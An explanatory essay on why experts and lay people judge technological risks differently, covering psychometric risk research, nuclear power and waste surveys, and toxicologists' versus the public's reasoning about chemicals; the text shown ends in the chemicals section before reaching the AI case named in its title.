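# Why experts and the public judge technological risks differently: nuclear power, chemicals, biotechnology and the case of AI

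## How researchers measure perceived risk

Perceived risk is how risky a person says a hazard is, which may be expressed as a score, a rank or a probability. Psychologists have collected these judgments since the 1970s for hazards ranging from bicycles to nuclear reactors. They have often found that specialists and non-specialists differ, on average, in their judgments of the same hazard, a result called the expert–lay gap. Specialists have usually judged the risks of nuclear power, chemicals and biotechnology to be lower than non-specialists have. Artificial intelligence seems to some observers to be the exception, with specialists more alarmed than everyone else, but whether it is depends a good deal on what researchers asked and whom they asked.

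Research on perceived risk grew out of the dispute over nuclear power. Even before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, stubborn opposition had caused costly delays to new American plants and political turmoil in several European countries, according to *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, psychologists at the Oregon research firm Decision Research. The industry expected its layers of safety systems to contain any accident, while opponents pictured hundreds of thousands of deaths. The public came to distrust the experts' assessments, and the experts complained of the public's "emotionalism". Cohen and Lichter's *Nuclear Power* (1983) described how activists, worried citizens and the mass media had come to dominate decisions that professionals once controlled, although most scientific experts still supported nuclear energy.

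### From accident records to questionnaires

*Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), by the engineer Chauncey Starr, was the first well-known attempt to determine how much risk people will accept. Starr inferred the answer from accident records rather than asking people. He assumed that society reaches an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes through trial, error and correction, so the records would already show what level of risk people accept. Economists call this method of inferring preferences from behaviour "revealed preference".

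Starr estimated the risk of death and the money value of the benefit for a handful of activities, and plotted one against the other. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, set out what he took from the plots. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The acceptable risk $R$ seemed to rise with roughly the third power of the benefit $B$:

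$$R \propto B^3$$

so that a doubled benefit would buy an eightfold risk. The death rate from disease seemed to serve as a psychological yardstick for everything else.

Otway and Cohen then fitted curves to the same data and got different results. The exponent for voluntary activities was 1.8. The involuntary curve rested on four points, and Starr had assigned no benefit to one of them, natural hazards; without it the exponent was about six. The two fitted curves crossed, so the ratio between them could not be a constant 1,000. Starr had also found a cube law in miners' wages, which rose with the danger of the work, but the relationship became nearly linear when Otway and Cohen subtracted the two dollars an hour that a miner would have earned in a safe job. The estimated benefit of electricity could be $1,000 or $100 per person, depending on the method. Starr had included caveats, which people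 who cited him often left out.

Their more lasting objection was that statistical records show how dangerous an activity has been, but people accept or refuse a risk according to how dangerous they think it is. To measure perceived risk, researchers therefore have to ask people for their judgments.

### The psychometric paradigm

In the 1978 study *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked people to rate many hazards on many scales, then looked for statistical structure in the average ratings. Researchers call this method the psychometric paradigm. The participants were 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, a liberal and environmentally minded group. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online, keeping the list of hazards and the wording almost intact. Their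 paper, *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), therefore shows what participants in such a study do.

In one study, participants received a list of 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, swimming, surgery, pesticides and nuclear power. Some participants judged only risks and others only benefits. Those judging risk considered the chance of dying from each item, directly or indirectly, and ignored its benefits. For electric power, for example, they included the risk to coal miners. They ranked the items by risk, gave the least risky a 10, and scored the rest relative to it, so a 20 meant twice as risky and a 200 meant twenty times as risky.

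Next, participants say whether each item's present risk is acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to become. Dividing the perceived risk by that factor gives the acceptable risk. In 2013, for example, motor vehicles had a perceived risk of 50 and needed to be 7.9 times safer, so their acceptable risk was 6.3. Researchers used this measure to test Starr's claim that people accept more risk from more beneficial activities. The 1978 results weakly supported him, with correlations between acceptable risk and perceived benefit of 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups, but the relation was absent in 2013.

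Finally, participants rate each hazard on nine qualities, using a scale from 1 to 7. Fox-Glassman and Weber's mean ratings for three of the hazards show why the method appealed to people trying to understand the nuclear dispute.

| Quality (meaning of a 7) | Nuclear power | Pesticides | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 5.08 | 4.57 | 3.86 |
| Harm delayed | 4.39 | 5.23 | 5.74 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 3.59 | 4.41 | 3.89 |
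| Unknown to science | 2.47 | 2.81 | 2.32 |
| Controllable by the person exposed | 2.19 | 3.30 | 3.52 |
| Old and familiar | 3.73 | 4.07 | 4.90 |
| Kills many at once | 5.97 | 3.81 | 2.01 |
| Dreaded at gut level | 5.28 | 3.67 | 2.49 |
| Certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 4.19 | 3.19 |

People know that nuclear plants and X-ray machines both involve radiation, but they picture a reactor as something that kills crowds and an X-ray as something that might harm a patient years later. Slovic and colleagues suspected that this image of nuclear power came from the atomic bomb.

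Many of the nine qualities travel together. Risks that people take on voluntarily, for instance, also tend to strike them as familiar and controllable. Factor analysis exploits this. The researchers correlate the nine scales with one another across the 30 hazards, and then look for a small number of underlying variables, the factors, that reproduce most of the correlations. Each scale has a loading on each factor, a number between −1 and 1 that works like a correlation. If $\lambda_j$ is the loading of scale $j$, the factor accounts for this share of the variation in the nine scales:

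$$\frac{1}{9}\sum_{j=1}^{9}\lambda_j^2$$

In a 1978 study, two factors explained 59% and 21% of the variance in ratings of risk characteristics. The larger factor, later called "unknown", was associated with involuntary, new and poorly understood risks. The smaller, later called "dread", mostly reflected fatality (a loading of 0.91), with weaker contributions from gut-level fear and the power to kill many people at once. The "dread" label fit these results imperfectly, since the scale measuring dread directly loaded slightly more on the "unknown" factor (0.67) than on the "dread" factor (0.60). In later studies with longer lists of characteristics, the dread factor took its current textbook form, combining uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed risks, while "unknown" covered harms that are unobservable, new, delayed and unfamiliar to science.

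Researchers can plot hazards on a map by their scores on the two factors, dread and unknown. The best-known map, in Slovic's 1987 *Science* article *Perception of Risk*, shows 81 hazards. Reactor accidents score very high on dread and above average on unknown. DNA technology scores near the very top on unknown but only a little above average on dread. Pesticides are also above average on both factors, but they score lower than reactor accidents on dread and lower than DNA technology on unknown. Diagnostic X-rays score below average on dread.

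The map changes over time. By 2013 nuclear power had dropped to tenth of 30 on the unknown factor while remaining extreme on dread, and the share of variation explained by dread had grown from 21% to 37%. Dread raised perceived risk, as expected, but being unknown lowered it. This fits poorly with the common idea that people fear a technology because it is new and obscure, though newness on its own still raised ratings. These results are tentative because they rest on only 30 data points and nine heavily overlapping scales.

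In this literature, "the public" also refers to an average, and many individuals' judgments are far from it. Kendall's coefficient of concordance measures how closely participants' rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For perceived risk, it was 0.50 in the fairly uniform Oregon group and 0.37 in the more mixed 2013 sample.

### Ratings, rankings and probabilities

A person can rank nuclear power as the riskiest hazard on a list, score it six times as risky as the item at the bottom, and still think a deadly accident next year extremely unlikely. These answers are consistent because ranking hazards, scoring how risky they are, and estimating the chance of an accident are different questions.

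A ranking shows only the order of hazards. A hazard's rank depends on what else is on the list, so it can come first among thirty even if the respondent regards them all as fairly harmless. A rating also shows how far apart the hazards are, but in units specific to the study. The order of the items hardly changed between 1978 and 2013 (a rank correlation of 0.83), yet the riskiest item's average rating fell from 250 to 77, so the drop does not show that Americans had become two-thirds less afraid. Ratings also have no right answer, because they reflect whatever the respondent means by "risky", which for most people includes more than the number of deaths.

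A numerical probability or an estimated number of deaths refers to a defined event over a defined period, so it can be wrong. People are good at ranking causes of death by frequency but poor at estimating how many people each one kills. Slovic and colleagues reported that when members of the League of Women Voters and college students estimated yearly deaths from 41 causes, they usually knew which causes were most and least common, but overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They thought homicide was about as common as death from stroke, which killed about 11 times as many people.

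Estimates of deaths also depend on how the question is worded. People who estimated the death rate from influenza directly gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Others learned that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated how many of them die. Their average answer was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000, less than a sixtieth of the first group's estimate. Accurate information about another hazard can also shift estimates. Participants who first heard how many people die from electrocution each year (1,000) gave lower estimates for most other causes of death than those who first heard the figure for motor accidents (50,000), in some cases by a factor of five.

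Two numbers about the same hazard may not be comparable. *Rating the Risks* (1979) reported how many deaths lay people expected from nuclear power if the next year were a disastrous one. Almost 40% expected more than 10,000, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one-in-two-million chance of happening in a given year. The lay figures are far larger, but they don't show how likely people thought such a disaster was.

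### Risk, benefit and liking

When researchers ask people to rate both the risks and the benefits of various activities, people tend to judge the riskier ones less beneficial. In reality, risk and benefit are more likely to be positively related, if anything, because societies tend to ban activities that are both dangerous and useless. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship*, linked the pattern in people's ratings to their overall evaluation of the activity. People who like a technology see it as both safer and more useful.

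The inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit may arise because people weigh pros against cons and report the net result whichever they are asked to rate. It may instead come from a quick feeling of like or dislike. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tried to distinguish these explanations by limiting response time. Fifty-four Australian psychology students rated 23 items for risk and benefit, and about half of the students had some five seconds per answer. Time pressure should weaken the inverse relation if it comes from careful weighing, and strengthen it if it comes from a quick feeling.

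The inverse relationship between students' ratings of risk and benefit was stronger under time pressure. For each item, the correlation across students averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, and 19 of the 23 items changed in the predicted direction. Within each student's own ratings, the difference was smaller (−0.45 against −0.33) and of borderline statistical significance. In a second experiment, information designed to make an item such as nuclear power look better or worse overall shifted judgments of both its risk and its benefit. Together, the experiments provide decent evidence that feelings influence these judgments, though the first alone would be weak support.

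Later literature tends to overlook that the 1978 study found little systematic relation between risk and benefit across its 30 items. Finucane and colleagues, for example, cite it as an instance of the inverse relation. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relation when they replicated the study in 2013. They had separate groups judge the risks and the benefits, and told those judging risks to disregard benefits and vice versa. The relation probably shows most clearly when one person answers both questions, because how much they like the item can then influence both answers.

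### Who counts as an expert

Studies have used the word "expert" for quite different people. In *Rating the Risks*, it meant professional risk assessors, whose judgments closely followed annual death tolls. Other surveys have questioned engineers, toxicologists or laboratory scientists. A toxicologist knows what dose of a compound harms an animal but may know little about how much of it reaches a farm worker. An engineer may understand a valve thoroughly without special insight into how a tired operator will handle it.

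People who know a machine well can still misjudge how often it fails. Slovic and colleagues described a test that used a diagram of the reasons a car may not start. When several major branches were left out, people should have assigned far more of the failures to "all other problems". College students raised that share much too little, and mechanics with about 15 years' experience did hardly better. In another study, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the true value, but all seven ranges missed it.

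People who have built a career on a technology presumably like it more than other people do, and if Finucane and colleagues are right, that alone would lower their risk ratings, regardless of what they know. Comparing nuclear engineers with the public therefore mixes the effects of knowledge and attachment more than comparing risk assessors with the public does.

Sometimes, however, specialists are the first to warn the public. Leading researchers in recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genetic material from different organisms, were the first to tell the public that newly created organisms might escape and contaminate the environment. They won praise for their sense of responsibility. But as the scenarios grew wilder and publicity spread, critics turned on the scientists themselves, who soon regretted raising the matter.

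## Nuclear power and nuclear waste: the first and largest gap

The best-known evidence of a gap between experts and the public is a set of rankings in *Rating the Risks*. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein gave a list of 30 activities and technologies to 40 members of the League of Women Voters, a group of college students, members of a business club called the Active Club, and 15 professional risk assessors.

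League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item on the list, while the business club ranked it eighth and the specialists 20th. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but the specialists ranked them seventh and the League 22nd. The specialists also thought electric power, surgery and swimming were riskier than the other groups did, and police work and mountain climbing much less risky. These ranks cannot show that the specialists were less worried overall, because moving one hazard down a list moves others up.

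The lay groups also disagreed among themselves. All three considered motorcycles, cars and handguns highly risky, and vaccinations, home appliances, power mowers and football relatively safe. But the business club thought pesticides and spray cans much safer than the other two groups did, and the students worried more about contraceptives and food preservatives and less about swimming. The League and the business club ranked nuclear power seven places apart, more than a third of the distance between the League and the specialists. The size of the gap between the public and the specialists therefore depended a good deal on which group represented the public.

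### What each group meant by risk

Slovic and colleagues next compared the risk scores with technical estimates of annual deaths, which they found for 25 of the 30 items. The correlation between these estimates and a group's average risk scores was 0.92 for the specialists, 0.62 for the League, 0.50 for the students and 0.56 for the business club. Squaring each correlation gives the share of variation that the scores and estimates have in common, which was about 85% for the specialists and between 25% and 38% for the lay groups. The researchers concluded that the specialists treated a technology's risk as synonymous with the number of people it kills in a year, while lay people also considered other things.

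The death estimates for handguns and commercial aviation came from counts of known victims, while those for nuclear and fossil-fuel power stations came from uncertain inferences about processes that no one fully understood. Professional risk assessors presumably knew their profession's published estimates, so part of the 0.92 correlation may reflect that familiarity.

Lay people ranked nuclear power first even though they gave it a low death toll for an average year. The researchers also asked how many times higher the toll would be in a disastrous year, and multiplied the two answers. This produced the very large figures described earlier. In the researchers' view, the potential for disaster explained much or all of the difference between nuclear power's perceived risk and its annual deaths. It explained much less about the other hazards, because disaster played only a small part in most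 of them.

The specialists knew that nuclear power had these alarming qualities. All four groups gave similar average ratings on the questionnaire's nine qualities, and nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every undesirable one. Yet the specialists' risk scores were unrelated to any of the nine. For the League and the students, Slovic and colleagues could predict the risk scores closely from four quantities: estimated deaths in a normal year, the disaster multiplier, dread, and the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal. The multiple correlation was 0.95, which is high even considering that four predictors fitted to at most 30 averages will tend to fit well.

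The standard explanation of the gap, based on these results, is that specialists and the public mean different things by "risk". Specialists mean expected deaths, while lay people also consider whether a hazard could cause a disaster, whether those exposed have any control over it, and whether the danger is shared fairly. James Flynn, a colleague of Slovic's at Decision Research, wrote in *Public Trust and the Future of Nuclear Power* (1992) that many people consider it irrelevant that nuclear power is less dangerous than smoking or driving. He thought there was "wisdom as well as error" in the public's view, because technical assessments usually leave out legitimate concerns.

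### Agreeing on the odds and disagreeing on the risk

To find the expected deaths from a hazard, an analyst multiplies each possible death toll by how often it should occur and adds up the results. If accidents that kill $n_i$ people happen on average $f_i$ times a year, the expected number of deaths per year is

$$E=\sum_i f_i\,n_i$$

*The Epistemology of Technological Risk* quotes a 1985 statement as typical of how analysts talk. According to the statement, the worst reactor meltdown they normally consider would kill 50,000 people, but its probability is one in 100 million per reactor per year, so it contributes only about 2% of the average health effects of reactor accidents. That is 0.0005 expected deaths per reactor per year. Someone who judges risk by expected deaths will find the meltdown almost negligible, while someone else may find it hard to stop thinking about the 50,000 people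 it could kill.

Two people can agree on every probability and still rank two hazards in opposite order. Suppose a mine kills ten workers a year, always in separate accidents, and a dam above a nearby town has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of bursting and drowning 5,000 people. Two neighbours accept these figures. One counts expected deaths per year, gets 10 for the mine and 5 for the dam, and calls the mine twice as risky.

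The other neighbour thinks 5,000 deaths at once are worse than 5,000 deaths spread over many years, because they would also destroy the town. She gives large accidents extra weight by raising each death toll to a power $a$ slightly greater than 1:

$$S=\sum_i f_i\,n_i^{\,a}$$

With $a=1.1$, the mine still scores 10, since each accident there kills one person. The dam scores $0.001\times 5{,}000^{1.1}$, or about 11.7, so it now ranks as riskier. Any $a$ above about 1.08 reverses the order. She could reach the same ranking on grounds of fairness, by giving more than twice as much weight to the death of a townsperson who had no say in the dam as to the death of a miner who took the job for its wages.

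If asked in a survey how many people the dam would kill, both neighbours would say none in an ordinary year and 5,000 in a disastrous one. Lay people's answers about nuclear power followed the same pattern, with low estimates for an ordinary year and high ones for a disastrous year. Because the neighbours agree on the facts, better measurements of the dam would not settle their disagreement. The philosopher Hansson argues in *Seven Myths of Risk* that such disagreements are legitimate. The myths he lists include the beliefs that "risk" must have a single meaning and that people should judge a risk's severity by its probability-weighted average harm.

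The real respondents, however, also disagreed with the engineers about facts. Many expected far more deaths in a disastrous year than the worst credible accident would cause according to the US government's study. The government's figure excludes later deaths, such as those from cancer, and this may explain some of the difference. Even so, the lay groups probably differed from the engineers both in what they thought a reactor accident could do and in what they counted as risk. The 1979 data cannot show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

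### Sjöberg's objection

Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, has been the most persistent critic of the standard explanation. He objected that the claim about experts rested on 15 people, and that experts, like everyone else, consider more than death counts. The small sample especially weakens the part of the claim that says the nine qualities had no bearing on experts' judgments. If some of the 15 gave weight to dread and others did not, averaging their scores could have hidden the influence of dread.

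In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, Sjöberg (2006) also criticized the standard account of how the public judges risk. According to that account, people react badly to technologies that are new, that they dread, or whose managers they distrust, while experts are "objective". Other researchers had replicated the findings many times, but Sjöberg gave this little weight because almost all of them had used the same method, which he considered misleading. He argued that novelty matters little, that researchers had measured dread badly, and that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained.

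That last criticism is compatible with the correlation of 0.95, because Slovic and colleagues were predicting a group's average score for each hazard, and averaging cancels most of the differences between people. Their model can explain why the League as a whole feared nuclear power more than vaccinations without explaining why one member feared it more than another did. To explain differences between individuals, Sjöberg (1998), in *Risk Perception*, put more weight on attitudes and moral values. Using a later Swedish survey, Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg (2009), in *Public risk perception of nuclear waste*, accounted for about 65% of the variation in how risky people thought the waste was. But fear of radiation was prominent in that analysis, and it is fairly close to fear of nuclear waste itself.

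Sjöberg claimed that experts' perceptions of risk have the same structure and level as the public's, except when experts judge risks they are responsible for managing. They then rate the risk as drastically smaller than the public does. On this account, the gap over nuclear power depends less on how experts define risk than on which experts the researchers asked.

Radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses, offers a partial test. *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018), from CARISMAND, a European project on culture and disasters, describes a 1994 study by Sjöberg and Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg of specialists in nuclear waste and ionising radiation. The specialists rated every hazard connected with nuclear technology as low, but rated radon as high as the public did. Their expertise had evidently not made them relaxed about radiation in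 general. This fits Sjöberg's account, since nuclear specialists do not manage radon in homes. But the standard account could also explain it, because someone who judged risk by counting deaths could also rate radon well above reactors.

Other evidence is less favourable to Sjöberg. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) reports that most radiation experts see medical X-rays and radon as riskier than the public does. Counting deaths could explain that difference, whereas Sjöberg's rule, taken strictly, predicts no difference for risks that the experts do not manage. The 1979 rankings also fit his rule poorly. The 15 specialists assessed risks for a living, and presumably few of them ran reactors, yet they ranked nuclear power twentieth.

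In a later explanation, from 2012, Slovic gave more weight to influences other than the definition of risk. He emphasised trust in a technology's managers and appreciation of its direct personal benefits, and wrote that differences in knowledge could not explain the gap in any simple way. A patient gets an obvious benefit from an X-ray and usually trusts the doctor who orders it, while a reactor supplies electricity that the customer could get from other sources.

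Some risk researchers have also moved away from contrasting calculating experts with emotional lay people. Speakers on a University of Stavanger podcast (2025) called it a misconception that lay people's risk perception is all feelings. They noted that it can include conscious judgments about consequences, uncertainties and probabilities, which are also the elements of a professional assessment. Researchers separately dispute whether experts judge risks more accurately, and Rowe and Wright, in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, found little evidence that they do.

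### Nuclear waste

Surveys about nuclear waste covered one hazard in detail and included far more specialists than the 15 surveyed in 1979. In *Decidedly Different*, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993) took questions from a national survey of the American public and put them to people attending a meeting of the American Nuclear Society. The questions covered the risks of high-level waste, trust in the programme's managers, the costs and benefits of an underground repository, and the images that a repository brought to mind. The specialists' opinions appeared to be very different from the public's on most questions, and their images suggested that they were thinking about the repository within a "vastly different conceptual framework".

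Most people who attend such a meeting have chosen to work with nuclear technology, so the comparison reflects their attachment to it as well as their knowledge. Nuclear scientists' views also vary by employer.

A Swedish study, *Physical and Managed Risk of Nuclear Waste* (Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg, 1997), is more revealing because it split the risk of waste into two parts. It compared 138 experts and 330 politicians with three samples of the public, 2,310 people in all. Respondents estimated how many years the waste could go on injuring people, which the study treated as a measure of physical risk. They also said how many metres down in bedrock a repository should be, which the study treated as a measure of "managed risk", the danger that remains after precautions. They answered both questions for low-level waste such as protective clothing, medium-level waste such as filters, and high-level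 waste, mainly used fuel.

The experts thought high-level waste would stay dangerous for about 20,000 years. The paper gives averages of 2,000 years for the public and 500 for the politicians, but it also reports that the politicians gave longer times than the public, so the two figures may be swapped. Either way, the experts expected the danger to last at least ten times as long as the public did, and they still wanted a shallower repository. Swedish plans at the time called for a depth of about 500 metres.

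Specialists were evidently calm about nuclear waste even though they thought it harmful. Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg attributed the experts' choice of repository depth to greater trust in the people managing the waste. Among the public and politicians, those who trusted waste experts more wanted somewhat shallower repositories, but the correlations were only −0.14 to −0.16, so trust accounted for less than 3% of the variation in preferred depth. Trust was even more weakly related to the estimates of time. The experts may also have had technical reasons for thinking a given thickness of rock sufficient, but the survey did not ask them to explain their choices.

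American researchers gave trust a much larger role. Flynn described a 1989 survey of residents of Nevada, where the federal government planned to build a nuclear waste repository. In a statistical model of the answers, trust in the Department of Energy predicted how risky people thought the repository was, and perceived risk predicted opposition. The prospect of new jobs and public revenue made little difference. The model fitted the data well, but a single survey cannot establish whether distrust or perceived risk came first, because someone who already fears a repository has a reason to distrust the agency that wants to build it.

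Sjöberg thought trust in organisations mattered only marginally compared with trust in science itself. Someone may believe that an agency is honest and competent but still doubt that anyone knows how buried waste will behave over thousands of years. More openness from the agency would do little to reassure them.

In September 1995, Storuman, a municipality of about 7,000 people in northern Sweden, held the country's first local referendum on nuclear waste, and 70.5% voted against letting the waste company continue its search for a site there. Drottz-Sjöberg then interviewed people on both sides and found that trust in the management of the risk was not the most crucial issue. Opponents spoke of tradition, personal control, future generations and the wilderness, while supporters wanted investment and jobs. Part of this disagreement was about what kind of place Storuman should be, which estimates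 of radiation doses would not have settled.

People's answers about nuclear waste also depend on the wording and setting of the question. In Sweden, 58% of respondents to a single polling question accepted a local repository, which led some observers to declare the issue "solved". Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg noted that anonymous surveys of broader populations found much less acceptance. In their 2009 paper, most respondents were unwilling to have high-level waste in their home region.

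### Public support since the 1970s

Pollsters usually ask whether people favour nuclear power, not how risky they think it is. Someone may consider reactors dangerous and still prefer them to burning coal. In Harris polls cited by Flynn, 63% of Americans favoured nuclear power and 19% opposed it in 1975. By 1988, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, 30% favoured it and 61% opposed it. Most scientific experts still supported nuclear energy in 1983, when Cohen and Lichter described the dispute.

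The consequences for the industry were severe. After Three Mile Island, American utilities cancelled, postponed or mothballed more than 100 reactors, on which they had already spent over $15 billion. The Shoreham plant in New York took 14 years and $5.5 billion to build. It received a federal operating licence, but the state took it over to decommission it before it had supplied any power. Flynn observed that years of safe operation did little to impress the public, while any sign that safety might be at risk had a tremendous effect.

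Environmental arguments for nuclear power did not persuade most people at that time. In a 1992 survey of 1,501 Canadians, Decision Research asked whether the country should rely more on nuclear power in light of acid rain, ozone damage and climate change. Although the question included these arguments for nuclear power, 49% disagreed and 45% agreed. More people strongly disagreed (22%) than strongly agreed (12%).

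American support for nuclear power later recovered, then fell again after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. In Pew Research Center polls, the public was evenly split over expanding nuclear power in October 2010 but opposed it by 52% to 39% after the accident (Associated Press, 2011). By 2022, support and opposition were again about equal and few Americans held strong opinions, according to *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), the Breakthrough Institute's review of 50 years of research. The review was written to help advocates communicate about nuclear energy.

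The Breakthrough Institute argued that elites overestimate how much the public knows or cares about nuclear energy, and that people's opinions about it mostly reflect their partisan, ideological and cultural identities. If so, some of the lay answers in these surveys may be based more on political allegiance than on a considered view of reactors. A study of nuclear waste for Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, found that political ideology was an important indicator of how risky legislators thought the waste was, but not of how scientists rated the risk.

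## Chemicals and biotechnology: how toxicologists, biologists and the public reason

Surveys about nuclear power mostly recorded how risky people thought it was, but researchers studying chemicals asked people directly about their reasoning. In *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic observed that humans have always judged poisons by instinct, using sight, taste and smell to detect unsafe food, water and air. Nobody can taste a trace of pesticide on an apple, so societies developed toxicology, the science of how substances harm living things. The researchers wanted to know how the public's assumptions about poisons differed from those of toxicologists.

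Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Writing the questions took almost a year, because each had to make sense to a layperson without seeming crude to a toxicologist. In a shorter version of the paper, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (Kraus had changed her surname to Neil) reported that they later put some of the questions to about 300 more people in Portland, 600 in a national market research study and over 3,000 others across the country.

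In *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1995) repeated much of the survey in Canada. They wrote to all 490 members of the Canadian Society of Toxicology, received 150 replies, and compared them with telephone interviews of 1,506 Canadian adults from the year before. Both groups rated 38 hazards on a four-step scale from "almost no health risk" to "high health risk". The public was more likely than the toxicologists to choose "high" for 36 of the 38, often by a wide margin. Both groups put smoking first, but the toxicologists placed most of the chemical hazards low on their list. Both groups were also asked whether they agreed with 26 statements of opinion, and the share agreeing differed by more than 20 percentage points on 17 of them.

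Fewer than a third of the Canadian toxicologists replied. Of those who did, 77% were men and most had doctorates or medical degrees, so some of the gap may reflect the toxicologists' sex and education. Education alone probably explains little of it, since college graduates in the American survey answered only slightly more like the toxicologists than other people did.

### Dose and response

Toxicologists' most important principle is that "the dose makes the poison". Any substance is harmful in a large enough amount, and a small enough amount of a notorious poison may do nothing detectable. A dose–response curve shows what share of a group suffers harm at each dose. For many poisons, toxicologists expect a threshold below which the body copes and nobody comes to harm. For carcinogens, substances that cause cancer, they often assume more cautiously that every dose adds some risk. The "one-hit"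 model is a simple version of this assumption:

$$P(d)=1-e^{-qd}$$

Here $P(d)$ is the added probability of cancer at a daily dose $d$, and $q$ measures how potent the substance is.

Suppose a chemical gives tumours to half the rats that receive 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every day, which makes $q$ about 0.0069. If people are as sensitive as rats, the one-hit model puts the added risk for someone who swallows a thousandth of a milligram per kilogram each day at about 7 in a million. A threshold model may put it at zero. A person who believes that exposure to a carcinogen leads to cancer would put it close to one, more than 100,000 times the one-hit estimate.

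Many lay people gave answers that fit this last belief. Fewer than half of the public in Portland, and fewer than a quarter of the national sample, recognised that exposure to a carcinogen does not make a person likely to get cancer later in life. Among Canadian toxicologists, more than four in five rejected the idea that an exposed person will probably get cancer, and 94% disagreed that chemicals are either safe or dangerous with nothing in between. The Canadian public was much more likely to accept both statements.

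Neil and colleagues could not establish exactly how lay people think a carcinogen works, but they thought the answers resembled beliefs about contagion. In such beliefs, even slight contact with a harmful thing passes on all of its harmfulness. Similarly, many people would refuse a drink that a cockroach had fallen into.

Lay people did recognise the importance of dose for prescription drugs. The researchers had predicted this because people have direct experience of medicines and know about overdoses. Lay people also viewed these drugs fairly favourably, even though they can do considerable harm. Many people evidently knew the principle but did not apply it to chemicals in general, so teaching it again might not change much.

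Some answers that look like ignorance of dose could also be reasonable preferences. The Canadian survey asked about tap water containing a tiny amount of a carcinogen, with a statement that read, in part, "I wouldn't drink it". Most toxicologists disagreed, but 19% agreed. Under the one-hit model, even a trace carries some risk, and a person who can easily get other water may see no reason to accept that risk. In daily life, 32% of the Canadian toxicologists said they tried hard to avoid chemicals, while 40% of the American public said they did everything they could to avoid them. The wording and the country differ, but the two groups seem closer in their habits than in their beliefs.

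The lay response to very small risks is harder to defend. About 30% of the American public did not agree that a lifetime cancer risk of one in 10 million from a chemical was too small to worry about. If all of the roughly 250 million Americans of the time had faced that risk, about 25 would have developed cancer from it over their lives.

### Animal tests and human cancer

Toxicologists cannot ethically feed people suspected carcinogens, so they give them to rats and mice. They have to extrapolate from rodents to humans and from large laboratory doses to the small ones people usually encounter. *Bridging the Data Gap From in vitro Toxicity Testing* (2018) describes whole-animal tests as having a very limited ability to predict human risk at environmental exposures.

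Kraus and colleagues found toxicologists and the public similarly divided over whether to trust animal tests. They had expected toxicologists to trust the tests more, since the profession depends on them. In Canada, 66% of toxicologists and 60% of the public agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. The researchers described both groups as lacking confidence. That is a little strong, given that most people in each group agreed, but it is striking that 30% of toxicologists rejected their own field's main method. The surveys recorded whether people agreed, but not why. Toxicologists probably had the two extrapolations in mind, while lay people may simply have thought that rats are too different from people.

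The two groups' answers diverged when the question mentioned cancer. The second statement was that if a study shows a chemical causes cancer in animals, "we can be reasonably sure" it will cause cancer in humans. Agreement fell to 51% among toxicologists and rose to 82% among the public. Toxicologists in industry were the least willing to agree. At least 22% of the public must therefore have accepted the cancer statement without accepting that animals are reliable predictors in general.

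Slovic and colleagues treated the public's answers as a sign that people see danger in any exposure. Dose could explain the toxicologists' answers too, because the statement does not say how much of the chemical the animals or the humans receive. But the lay position need not be confused. A person who worries more about missing a real danger than about raising a false alarm would think that a clean result in rats cannot prove a chemical safe, but that tumours in rats are still a good reason to avoid it.

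The public also readily inferred causes from human cases. The American questionnaire described birth defects in a region where people had used pesticides. The researchers considered this evidence too weak to show that the pesticides were responsible, but lay respondents tended to blame the pesticides.

Toxicologists disagreed a good deal among themselves when interpreting real data. The Canadian survey gave them a summary of a two-year study of bromoethane, an industrial chemical identified only as "Chemical B". American government researchers had tested it separately on male rats, female rats, male mice and female mice, and an expert panel had graded the evidence of cancer in each group. The toxicologists received the same grading criteria. On female mice, where the evidence was clear, 56% matched the panel's grade, but about a third or fewer did on each of the other three groups. Only eight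 people matched it on all four. For female rats, 39% of toxicologists saw clear or some evidence of cancer, 27% called the evidence equivocal and 21% saw none.

A second exercise involved a rubber additive that contaminates the teats of babies' bottles. It had damaged rats' stomachs at around 500 milligrams per kilogram, equivalent to 2.5 grams for a five-kilogram baby. Most toxicologists (69%) rated the risk of using it in rubber as low or moderate, but 49% said its presence in the teats was unacceptable and only 25% said it was acceptable. So some toxicologists, too, considered the risk modest but still thought it unacceptable to expose infants to it.

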